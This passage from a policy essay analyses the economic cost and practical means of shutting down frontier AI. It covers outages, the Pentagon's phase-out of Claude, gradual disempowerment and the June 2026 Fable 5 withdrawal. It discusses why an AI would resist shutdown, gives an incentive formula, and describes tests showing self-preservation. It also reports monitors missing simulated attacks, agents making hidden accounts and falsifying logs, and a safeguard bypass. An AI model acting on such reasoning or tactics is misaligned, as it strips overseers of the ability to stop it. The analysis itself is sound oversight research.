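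*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study small investors, and concluded that AI leads them to herd, or trade alike, which adds a new risk to the market. Neither study measures a loss to the economy. An investor who waits two hours to buy a share may be no worse off, and some of the missing trades were probably bad.

More recent outages have been short as well. On 29 September 2026, errors spread across Claude's chat service, coding tool and programming interface at 14:00 UTC. A second fault then stopped many people from signing in, but most services were working again by 14:59, according to Claude Status (2026), Anthropic's public log of faults. Nobody has published an estimate of what the outage cost. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a study of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini failures up to November 2025,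 but it too concerns share prices. Researchers study markets because exchanges record every trade. Hospitals and factories keep no comparable public record, though an outage there might do more harm.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study. The researchers asked heavy users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days, write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, and then be interviewed. Ten people completed the study, six of them students.

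The ten participants got through the week without going back to how they had worked before chatbots. They postponed some tasks until the study ended and dropped others. One stopped correcting the English in emails to a professor. Another rearranged a schedule and worked overtime after finding how long the materials took to prepare. A few asked colleagues for help and found them better than the chatbot. The study has no comparison group. Participants also knew that the chatbots would be back on the fifth day, so postponing work made sense. They couldn't have done that in a year-long shutdown. One participant said she would have refused to take part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

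### The Pentagon's seven months

The US military had to give up Anthropic as a supplier permanently. In early 2026 it wanted the company to remove some of Claude's restrictions, and Anthropic refused, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The order arose from a dispute over terms of use, and nobody had claimed that Claude was out of control, but the case shows how long a large organisation takes to remove a frontier model from its work.

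The Pentagon gave itself about six months, until the end of August, to phase out Claude. Claude was already part of several systems, including Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, where it sorted and analysed intelligence. More than three months into the phase-out, the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

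The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the order. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay past the deadline at more than a month. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, puts it at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The shorter figure is probably right, because the South Korean report appeared on 6 October, five weeks after the deadline.

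Other parts of the government moved at different speeds. Some teams at the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by June (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). In September the Pentagon was insisting that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, while the Commerce Secretary described the company and Trump as "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban later that month (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Yet by 27 October the government's purchasing agency was offering federal agencies 40% off Claude (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

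The Pentagon kept Claude running while staff prepared its replacements, so in an emergency it would have needed less than seven months to stop using it. If Hegseth had cut Claude off in a day, the intelligence analysts would have gone back to slower methods and the armed forces would have kept operating. But the seven months covers only a change of supplier. If the danger had come from something all frontier models share, the Pentagon would have had to drop OpenAI's and Google's models too, and it would have had nothing equivalent to switch to.

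Whoever orders the shutdown of an AI that people depend on can therefore either wait for a replacement or cut the service off at once. Waiting keeps C low but adds months to the execution lag. In the two-year takeoff considered earlier, the window lasts 12 months, and a transition as slow as the Pentagon's would use up seven of them, not counting the time needed to notice the danger and decide. An immediate shutdown avoids this delay, but users bear the full loss.

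### Do people forget how to do the work?

If people lose skills while they use AI, withdrawing it leaves them worse off than if they had never had it. A study of Polish doctors suggests that this loss of skill can happen quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) covered four centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after.

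Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After it arrived, they found one in only 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Inexperience can't explain the drop, because all 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload when the tool came in might explain the drop in the doctors' detection rate. The researchers also didn't follow the doctors for long enough to learn whether the rate recovers after a few weeks without AI. If it does, the skill was only out of use, and C should include a short dip; otherwise, hospitals would need to retrain people. Nobody has measured which of these happens, though it matters a great deal for a year-long shutdown.

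People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they hadn't used before, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The assisted group was barely faster, and in a quiz afterwards it averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. Assisted programmers who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who simply had it write the code. One of the South Korean diarists, a junior developer, saw the same problem in himself and called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

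Using AI can also teach people. Customer-support agents at one company who had worked with AI-suggested replies remained more productive than they had been before using the tool, even when a technical fault removed the suggestions. They seem to have learned from the better replies. Whether people learn or forget probably depends on whether the AI shows them how to do the work or does it for them. Developers are increasingly selling AI agents that do the work, so the evidence from customer support may already be too optimistic.

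### A month without frontier models

As a rough estimate, if the 41% of American workers who used generative AI at work in late 2025 produced 10% less without it, national output would fall by about 4% during a shutdown. The assumed 10% drop is high compared with the 2.8% of hours that Danish users reported saving in the early surveys. Over a month, the loss would be about a day and a quarter of national output, worth roughly $100 billion. If those workers produced only half as much as usual, the loss would be about six days of output.

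Both figures are well below the smaller loss in the worked example, which was 18 days of output. A month's shutdown would lose that much only if the economy ran at 40% of its normal level throughout. By this estimate, a month's pause would be warranted today on much weaker evidence than the example required, provided that someone used the month to remove the danger. If the same model came back unchanged, the pause would have prevented very little.

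The calculation assumes that losses simply add up, but one loss may cause others. A hospital that can't schedule an operation loses the surgeon's and anaesthetist's work as well as the scheduler's. The total therefore depends on how many organisations use AI for a step that the rest of their work requires. The table gives a judgement of each sector's losses over a month in which older and weaker models keep running. It leaves out cyber defence, where attackers might keep AI that the defenders had lost.

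| Sector | Could it manage for a month? | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms outside technology | Yes; most report no use of AI | Reliance on AI inside software they buy |
| Investment research and trading | Yes, with fewer forecasts and trades | Any outage longer than a few weeks |
| Software development | Yes, but more slowly | Output after the loss of coding agents, as opposed to chatbots |
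| Hospitals | Mostly; specialised tools for reading scans don't need frontier models | How many have given scheduling or triage to an agent |
| US armed forces | Probably, with slower intelligence analysis | Almost everything, since the work is classified |
| Frontier AI developers | Yes, though research would slow sharply | Whether staff can maintain code that AI wrote |
| Electricity, water and payments | Unknown | Which operators use frontier models, and for what |

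Old evidence is most likely to mislead in software. The Italian programmers lost a chatbot that answered questions, whereas a programmer in late 2026 may give an agent a task that would take a skilled person a day. A fall of 6.4% probably far understates what that programmer would lose, but nobody knows by how much.

AI developers probably depend on AI more than any other users. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a month without it would set the company's research back by about 12 days. That delay would hurt the company, but it might benefit the public if the reason for the shutdown was that AI was improving too fast to control.

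The blank in the last row is the most serious. A regulator could fill it without new research by asking each operator of essential services to switch off its frontier models for a day and report what broke. Banks and hospitals already run similar drills for power cuts.

### If institutions stop needing people

Adding up the output lost in a shutdown assumes that governments will keep caring about the same losses as the people they govern. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could stop being true even if no AI seizes power or misbehaves.

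Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people at all. One reason is formal controls, such as votes, laws and customers' choices. Another is that institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas. A government that treats its citizens badly risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think the formal controls depend partly on this need for people and would weaken if it went away.

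AI could gradually remove the need for people. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over its rivals, so they do the same. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. It then has more reason to please the companies and less to serve its citizens, much as rulers who live off oil revenue can neglect their people. The companies can spend their money on lobbying and AI-written media, which weakens the public's ability to object. Each change makes the next one easier, and the final result can come about without anyone choosing it.

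Officials might therefore count C differently from the public when considering a shutdown. Suppose AI provides most of a government's revenue and does most of its administration. Switching it off would ruin the government, even if most citizens were by then getting little from AI and wanted it gone. Only officials could order the shutdown, and they would have good reason to refuse even if the citizens were right to want it.

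Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he doubts this could happen if developers learn to make individual AI systems do what their users intend, at little extra cost. People could then have capable AI advisers of their own, which could warn them that they were losing influence and help them vote, invest and organise against it. It would be odd for people with such help to gradually lose power without noticing.

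The reply works well against the idea that nobody would notice. It works less well against the competition that drives the process, because people can see where the process leads and still each do better by going along with it. It also depends on citizens' advisers being a match for those of companies and governments, which can afford much more computing power. However, the comparison with oil is less discouraging than it looks. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and its government has remained accountable to its voters. Formal controls can evidently outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes, at least where those controls were already strong, though Norway still needs its citizens to work.

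The Danish records suggest that the process had hardly begun by late 2024. AI had not changed pay or hours in Denmark by even 2%, so the country still needed its workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the warning signs would be wages making up a smaller share of national income and AI companies paying a larger share of tax. Statistical offices and finance ministries already collect the figures needed to track both.

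## What would protect an AI from being shut down?

A government that depends on AI revenue would resist a shutdown even if the AI did nothing to protect itself. An AI's defensive power includes such support, its own abilities, and the protection it gives others, such as a bank that relies on it to keep out hackers. According to one argument, people will have good reason to shut down a dangerous AI only when they no longer can. This assumes that defensive power grows with capability. Some sources of defensive power do, such as hacking skill, but users' affection for a chatbot depends little on its capability.

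### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

An AI has a reason to avoid being shut down if it has a goal that it can pursue better by running, even if it doesn't fear death. Suppose the hospitals' agent aims to fill as many operating slots as possible, and staff plan to shut it down with 300 slots still to fill. If it could lock the staff out of the booking system, it would fill more slots, so its goal gives it a reason to lock them out. An agent that aimed to cut costs or cure a disease would have the same reason.

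Let V be what the AI would achieve by its own standards if it kept running, v what it would achieve if people shut it down, s the chance that resisting works, and k what resisting would cost it by those standards. Resisting pays when

s × (V − v) > k

If the agent has a 50% chance of locking staff out, resisting is worth 150 slots to it. Its developer could make it comply by training it to treat disobeying staff as if it were as bad as losing 500 slots. But for an agent that ran five times as many operating theatres and had a 90% chance of success, resisting would be worth 1,350 slots, so the 500-slot penalty would no longer be enough. The incentive to resist therefore tends to grow with capability, unless the AI treats obedience as a rule that no gain can outweigh. The incentive is smaller if the AI cares only about its current task, since a model that just wants to finish one email loses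 very little when someone stops it.

An AI may not act on this incentive. Thorstad replies that an AI might care more about respecting people's wishes than about staying on, which amounts to saying that k could be large. Oliver Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* is less optimistic. It treats building an AI that reliably accepts shutdown, a property called corrigibility, as an unsolved technical problem.

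Some leading models resisted shutdown in tests by Schlatter and colleagues. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5, showed self-preserving behaviour. But these tests use invented situations, which a model may recognise as tests. Developers have also released more capable models since then. A model that tries to avoid shutdown in a test might still fail to avoid it when operators control its machines.

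### Six properties that make a system hard to stop

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Sourbut whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Setting motives aside, he described six properties that make any system hard to stop: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Enough of any one of them can make a system very hard to unplug.

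Rapidity means that a system gains power faster than people can react. It depends more on the pace of progress than on how capable the system already is. Sourbut recommends anticipating the danger and building cautiously, and thinks faster ways to switch off servers would help only a little. Sourbut is probably right about servers, since Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June 2026. Noticing the danger and deciding what to do can take much longer, so speeding up those steps would save more time.

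Imperceptibility can mean that people fail to notice how powerful a system has become, or that they know it is powerful but don't see that it is dangerous. Sourbut points out that watching a system's behaviour without understanding its inner workings can't give a general guarantee of how it will behave. If the hospitals' agent passes 1,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it will fail in fewer than about 0.3% of later cases, but only if those cases resemble the trials. They don't if the agent behaves well because it recognises that it is in a trial, and more capable models are likely to be better at recognising this. Tools that show what is happening inside a model would help, as would keeping models that nobody understands out of high-stakes work.

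Robustness comes from having no single point of failure. Anyone who wants to stop a robust system must find and disable every part that can keep it running. If 100 copies are running and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each, they have only a 37% chance of finding them all. Today this is mainly a problem with copies outside the developer's control, because developers know which machines they are using. Robustness doesn't necessarily increase with a model's capability, since engineers also build it into quite simple services. Sourbut sees no clear way to reduce robustness.

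Dependence, the fourth property, protects an AI because those who would lose by its removal may fight to keep it.

An AI could use weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection against an attempt to disable it, or hold them in reserve as a deterrent. Hacking ability is growing. In December 2026 two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An AI with that skill might steal the passwords it needed to stay running, but the test doesn't show that it could defeat an operator who can cut the power. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff stopped them. Better security and keeping weapons out of AI's control would both weaken these defences.

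Expansionism means that a system can copy itself or gather more resources. This growth can look small for a long time and then become very fast. Defenders can contain it without finding every copy at once. If the number of copies doubles each day, they have to remove more than half of the total after each doubling. Removing 60% would shrink the total by a fifth each day, and 1,000 copies would be gone in about a month, while removing only 40% would let the total grow by a fifth each day. Containment becomes harder if more capable copies hide better or multiply faster. Sourbut suggests licensing and monitoring computing power, but thinks this would probably come too late once an AI was already copying itself.

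He expects companies to supply rapidity, robustness and dependence themselves, because all three help them compete for customers. He thinks the other three are more likely to appear after AI becomes aware of its own situation. The hacking results suggest that some abilities needed for defence are appearing early, through developers' ordinary efforts to make models more capable.

### When attackers have AI too

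Withdrawing an AI can expose the people it protects, even if the AI never resists. A bank may use a model to find flaws in its software and spot intruders. If criminals have similar tools, an order to withdraw the model could make the bank easier to attack.

Attackers do have such tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency mainly blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to companies' models. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

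A shutdown order to one company would cut off criminals who had bought resold access to its models, but not those running open-weight models on their own machines, because nobody can recall the weights. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters, and assumes that without AI, defenders stop 80% of attempted break-ins.

| Who has AI | Attempts a month | Share stopped | Successful break-ins |
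|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250 | 80% | 50 |
| Both sides, now | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| Attackers only, now | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Both sides, with more capable AI | 4,000 | 98.75% | 50 |
| Attackers only, with more capable AI | 4,000 | 80% | 800 |

Defenders suffer 50 break-ins a month when nobody has AI, and the same number when both they and the attackers have it. As AI improves, the harm from withdrawing only the defenders' AI grows from 150 extra break-ins to 750. This growing reliance is easy to miss because the number of break-ins stays at 50 while both sides have AI. An AI's protection from shutdown can therefore grow with its capability even if AI makes no one safer overall.

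The last row is too pessimistic if the order applies to only one company, because the bank could use another company's model or the same open-weight models as the attackers. It would lose any advantage the withdrawn model gave it and would need time to connect and test a replacement. The AI is much better protected from shutdown if the order covers every company's models and the bank has no substitute ready.

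It is also weaker than it looks because much of the danger comes from old flaws. Martin quotes the NCSC's statement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals. An organisation could raise the 80% in the table by fixing these flaws, without using AI.

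Defenders can also use AI to fix flaws now and keep the benefit if they lose the AI later. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers run, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Those repairs would remain after a shutdown, but attackers with AI would keep looking for new flaws. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that advances in frontier models change the risk for every organisation, so old repairs may not be enough for long.

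Another way to weaken this protection is to let chosen defenders keep the model. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that after the June withdrawal, Anthropic's Mythos 5 came back only for approved organisations. Exemptions like this make sense when the danger is misuse by criminals. But if the model itself might disobey or sabotage its users, it would be a mistake to leave it running inside the banks and power companies that most need protection.

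### Users and companies

Sourbut predicted that the first resistance to unplugging AI might come as much from emotional attachment and concern for the AI's welfare as from economic need. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o partly supports this prediction. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, users complained of losing a warmer companion and persuaded the company to restore it within days. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite renewed protests. By then, OpenAI said, only about 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day.

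The protests delayed the retirement by about six months, which shows that a small, committed group can influence a company that wants to keep its customers. But they are weak evidence of how users would respond to the shutdown of a dangerous AI. OpenAI was retiring an old product and never had to ask users to give up a model because it might cause a catastrophe. Some users might have accepted that reason, and others might have thought it was an excuse.

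Attachment doesn't seem to grow with capability, since these users preferred GPT-4o to the more capable GPT-5. A developer can therefore reduce this protection without making its models less useful, for example by not designing them to act like friends or partners. It can also give users notice and promise to preserve the weights, as Anthropic does. That promise may also reassure people who worry about the AI's welfare. Sourbut thinks this worry is probably misplaced for current systems but admits that nobody knows. If the worry is justified, harm to the AI counts against shutting it down, though the harm is probably smaller if the AI can be restarted.

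Companies and investors have more power than users, and they stand to lose more money. A developer with sales of $30 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion if a government shut down all its models for a month. It may also need future sales to repay the lenders who financed its data centres. The company might fear losing customers permanently to a rival more than losing a month's income. If better models earn more, commercial protection probably grows with capability, although competition can keep prices down.

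So far this protection has been fairly weak against shutdowns of a single model. Anthropic obeyed the June order despite objecting to it, and OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra without an order. Shutting down a developer's whole range would be a harder test, because customers couldn't go back to an older model. Stopping every company at once would remove the fear of losing customers to a rival, but it would also give the whole industry a reason to fight the order. Making developers pay for the damage their systems cause would help, because it would give investors a reason to want a dangerous system stopped.

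### Britain's case against a kill switch

In September 2026 the UK government rejected an emergency power to shut down AI, which Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during a security or operational emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

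The Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026) gives the fullest account of the government's reasons. A spokesperson said that blocking access to the models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, that companies are responsible for making their products safe, and that the cybersecurity bill would strengthen the country's defences. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026).

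The point about other countries is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to stop frontier development or an attack run from abroad. It is a weaker argument against the amendment, which covered data centres and the AI systems in them. If a dangerous agent were running on a server in Manchester, a minister with this power could order its shutdown whatever happened overseas. Making companies responsible for safety also doesn't settle what the government should do when a company fails. Better defences would help in either case, and Britain could have both those and a switch.

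After Washington blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Downing Street spent days lobbying for an exemption, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. One source put the chance of special treatment at zero. If the report is right, an allied government tried to keep an AI available but had little influence over the decision because the company and its models were under American control.

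That could change as countries prepare for the next shutdown. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski at the University of Surrey recommend running frontier AI in Britain to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and negotiating guarantees of access between governments. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem* argues that British firms should rely less on foreign technology. This is sensible advice for a country worried about losing a service. But if the weights were on British servers, an American order might no longer be enough to stop the model, and a guarantee of access might forbid the order. A shutdown that later looks unnecessary can make the next one harder by giving countries a reason to take these precautions.

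### Would a rival carry on?

Governments may also refuse to shut down AI because they fear that a rival will keep developing it. This fear protects frontier development as a whole more than any single model, since a country can withdraw one model without falling far behind.

Suppose two countries run similar AI systems, each with a 0.25% chance of causing a disaster that would lose each country 50 years of national output. If a shutdown has an 80% chance of working, a country that shuts down its own system reduces its expected loss by 0.8 × 0.0025 × 50 = 0.1 years of output. Suppose the shutdown also loses it 0.05 years of output, plus another 0.1 if its rival carries on and pulls ahead. A country that acts alone would lose 0.15 years to save 0.1, so neither shuts down. If both shut down, each loses 0.05 years and saves 0.2, because the risk from both systems falls.

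This supports the case for an agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, made that case in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They asked him to back a separate bill from Sobel, which would ban superintelligence in Britain, and to build "a coalition of the willing" that would lead to an international agreement. The government wouldn't support the ban, but it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A coalition would remove its members' fear of their rivals only if those rivals joined it.

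Each country would also need to know that the other had stopped. If fear of falling behind is the only obstacle, reliable inspection is enough, because a country that knows its rival has stopped gives up 0.05 to save 0.1. But if a country would also gain 0.1 by pulling ahead while its rival stood still, stopping would mean giving up 0.15 to save the same 0.1. It would then do better by cheating, even though both countries are better off if both stop. An agreement would need penalties as well as inspections to restrain a country that wanted to pull ahead.

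Rivalry may strengthen as AI becomes more capable, because a lead brings more military and economic power. But the shared danger may also grow, giving both countries more reason to cooperate. On 30 November Burnham, who had been talking to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, said that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could build itself without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. One of its principles is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

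On 11 September a peer asked what Britain was discussing with other governments about superintelligence. The Foreign Office's answer of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described sharing information and chairing a network that measures and evaluates advanced AI. By November the emphasis had clearly changed, and the prime minister wanted an agreement on what AI must and must not do. His announcement included £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not include a power to order a shutdown. The AI-powered defences could make Britain safer from attack, but they could also give it another reason to keep AI running.

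## What can be switched off today, and how quickly?

Operators can stop a single agent within minutes if they know which machines and passwords it uses. A developer can withdraw a model within hours. No developer has yet tried to shut down all its models, and no government or group of governments has the means to stop all frontier development. Stopping an agent or withdrawing a model is this quick only if the people who control the machines follow the order and no copies are running elsewhere.

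### From monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an out-of-control AI in six steps, from the most precise and least disruptive to the bluntest. The first is monitoring by the developer or by the organisation that uses the AI. It fails if the AI hides what it is doing or if nobody is watching closely enough.

Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. It must have caught the other 12 in some trials but not all, so its average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was between 23% and 47%. These attacks were specially designed, and an ordinary malfunction may be easier to spot. OpenAI wants to go beyond monitoring and build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That could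 cut the decision lag from half an hour to seconds, but a false alarm would stop useful work just as quickly.

The next step is to disconnect the AI from the network or cancel its passwords. Cancelling a password that the operator knows about takes moments. MuleSoft, the Salesforce company that sells an agent kill switch, says the switch's order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But operators can't cancel passwords they don't know exist, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. If the hospitals' agent had made itself a second account in the booking system a month ago, IT staff who cancelled the first would think they had finished. To be sure of locking the agent out, they would have to reset every account, including those of the nurses and surgeons.

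If that fails, the developer can shut down the model. This doesn't help if copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control, which can happen even if nobody steals the model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The contract limits what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs to hide the break-ins from the firm's monitoring.

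The company that runs the data centre could then turn off the machines, but it may be unwilling or hard to reach, or the agent may have broken into its systems too. A court order would deal with an unwilling company, but getting one takes time. Officials could instead try to force internet companies to cut the data centre's connections. They would have to reach many firms, using legal powers that are untested or meant for something else, and a single missed connection could be enough for the agent.

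Cutting off grid electricity is the last step, but data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Suppose the data centre in the hospital example has two days of generator fuel. The board decided on a shutdown 12 hours before the agent finished copying itself to outside machines. If the board had relied on cutting grid power, the agent would have finished with 36 hours of fuel left. The data centre's staff could have turned off the generators as well, so a cooperative operator is more useful than control of the grid.

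The last step is weaker still because American officials have no quick, lawful way to order it. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms won't act voluntarily. They also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem, because it would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. But it wouldn't help much with the imagined hacking agent, which the developer can't reach.

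Colgan and colleagues expect a power cut to be useful only in a middle range of cases. The lower steps should be enough for a minor fault, and in an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The middle cases involve a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that people can identify but whose software nobody can stop. Even then, cutting the power won't work if the AI can move to other machines faster than people can find it and issue an order.

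Six steps also give less protection than their number suggests, because several can fail together. Suppose monitoring, password controls and the developer's off-switch each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will fail in one emergency out of a thousand. But an AI that fed its operator false logs could get past all three, since nobody cancels passwords or withdraws a model without knowing that something is wrong. The chance of losing all three could then be close to one in ten. A capable AI could also deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard simultaneous failures as something a hostile AI would try to cause, rather than bad luck.

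Higher steps also do more damage to bystanders, a problem Feldgoise and colleagues warned about with broad measures in general. If an agent used eight of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, cutting the power would also stop the 9,992 chips doing other people's work. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, controlled by different companies. Officials would use up part of the usable window finding out where the trouble is coming from and who controls each measure before giving an order, and then checking that the measures worked.

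### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence on how quickly a model can be switched off comes from June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse for hacking. A small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, with fewer protections, to help them defend computer systems.

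On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told White House officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called again at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it didn't explain.

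The Commerce Department's written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It covered every foreign national in the world, including the company's foreign employees. That evening the blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and an error message suggested Opus 4.8 instead. All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

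The government never published the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order rested on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about products that foreign military-intelligence services might obtain. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

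David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5, and had reluctantly issued the order when he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a claim that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this suspicion to the company. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received, but in both accounts the company refused a request and then complied when the government issued an order.

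Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at the company's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had simply asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

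Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. F in the cost-benefit rule was therefore low, even though the shutdown itself worked perfectly.

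The government's best argument is that the bypass might have been a sign of worse to come. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic itself had said an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, so a way around them deserved quick attention regardless of what it was first used to do. It is harder to justify a worldwide withdrawal before anyone had checked whether other models could do the same thing.

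Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for selected users, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

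Some web pages wrongly date the return to 18 or 19 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew the same claim after finding that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

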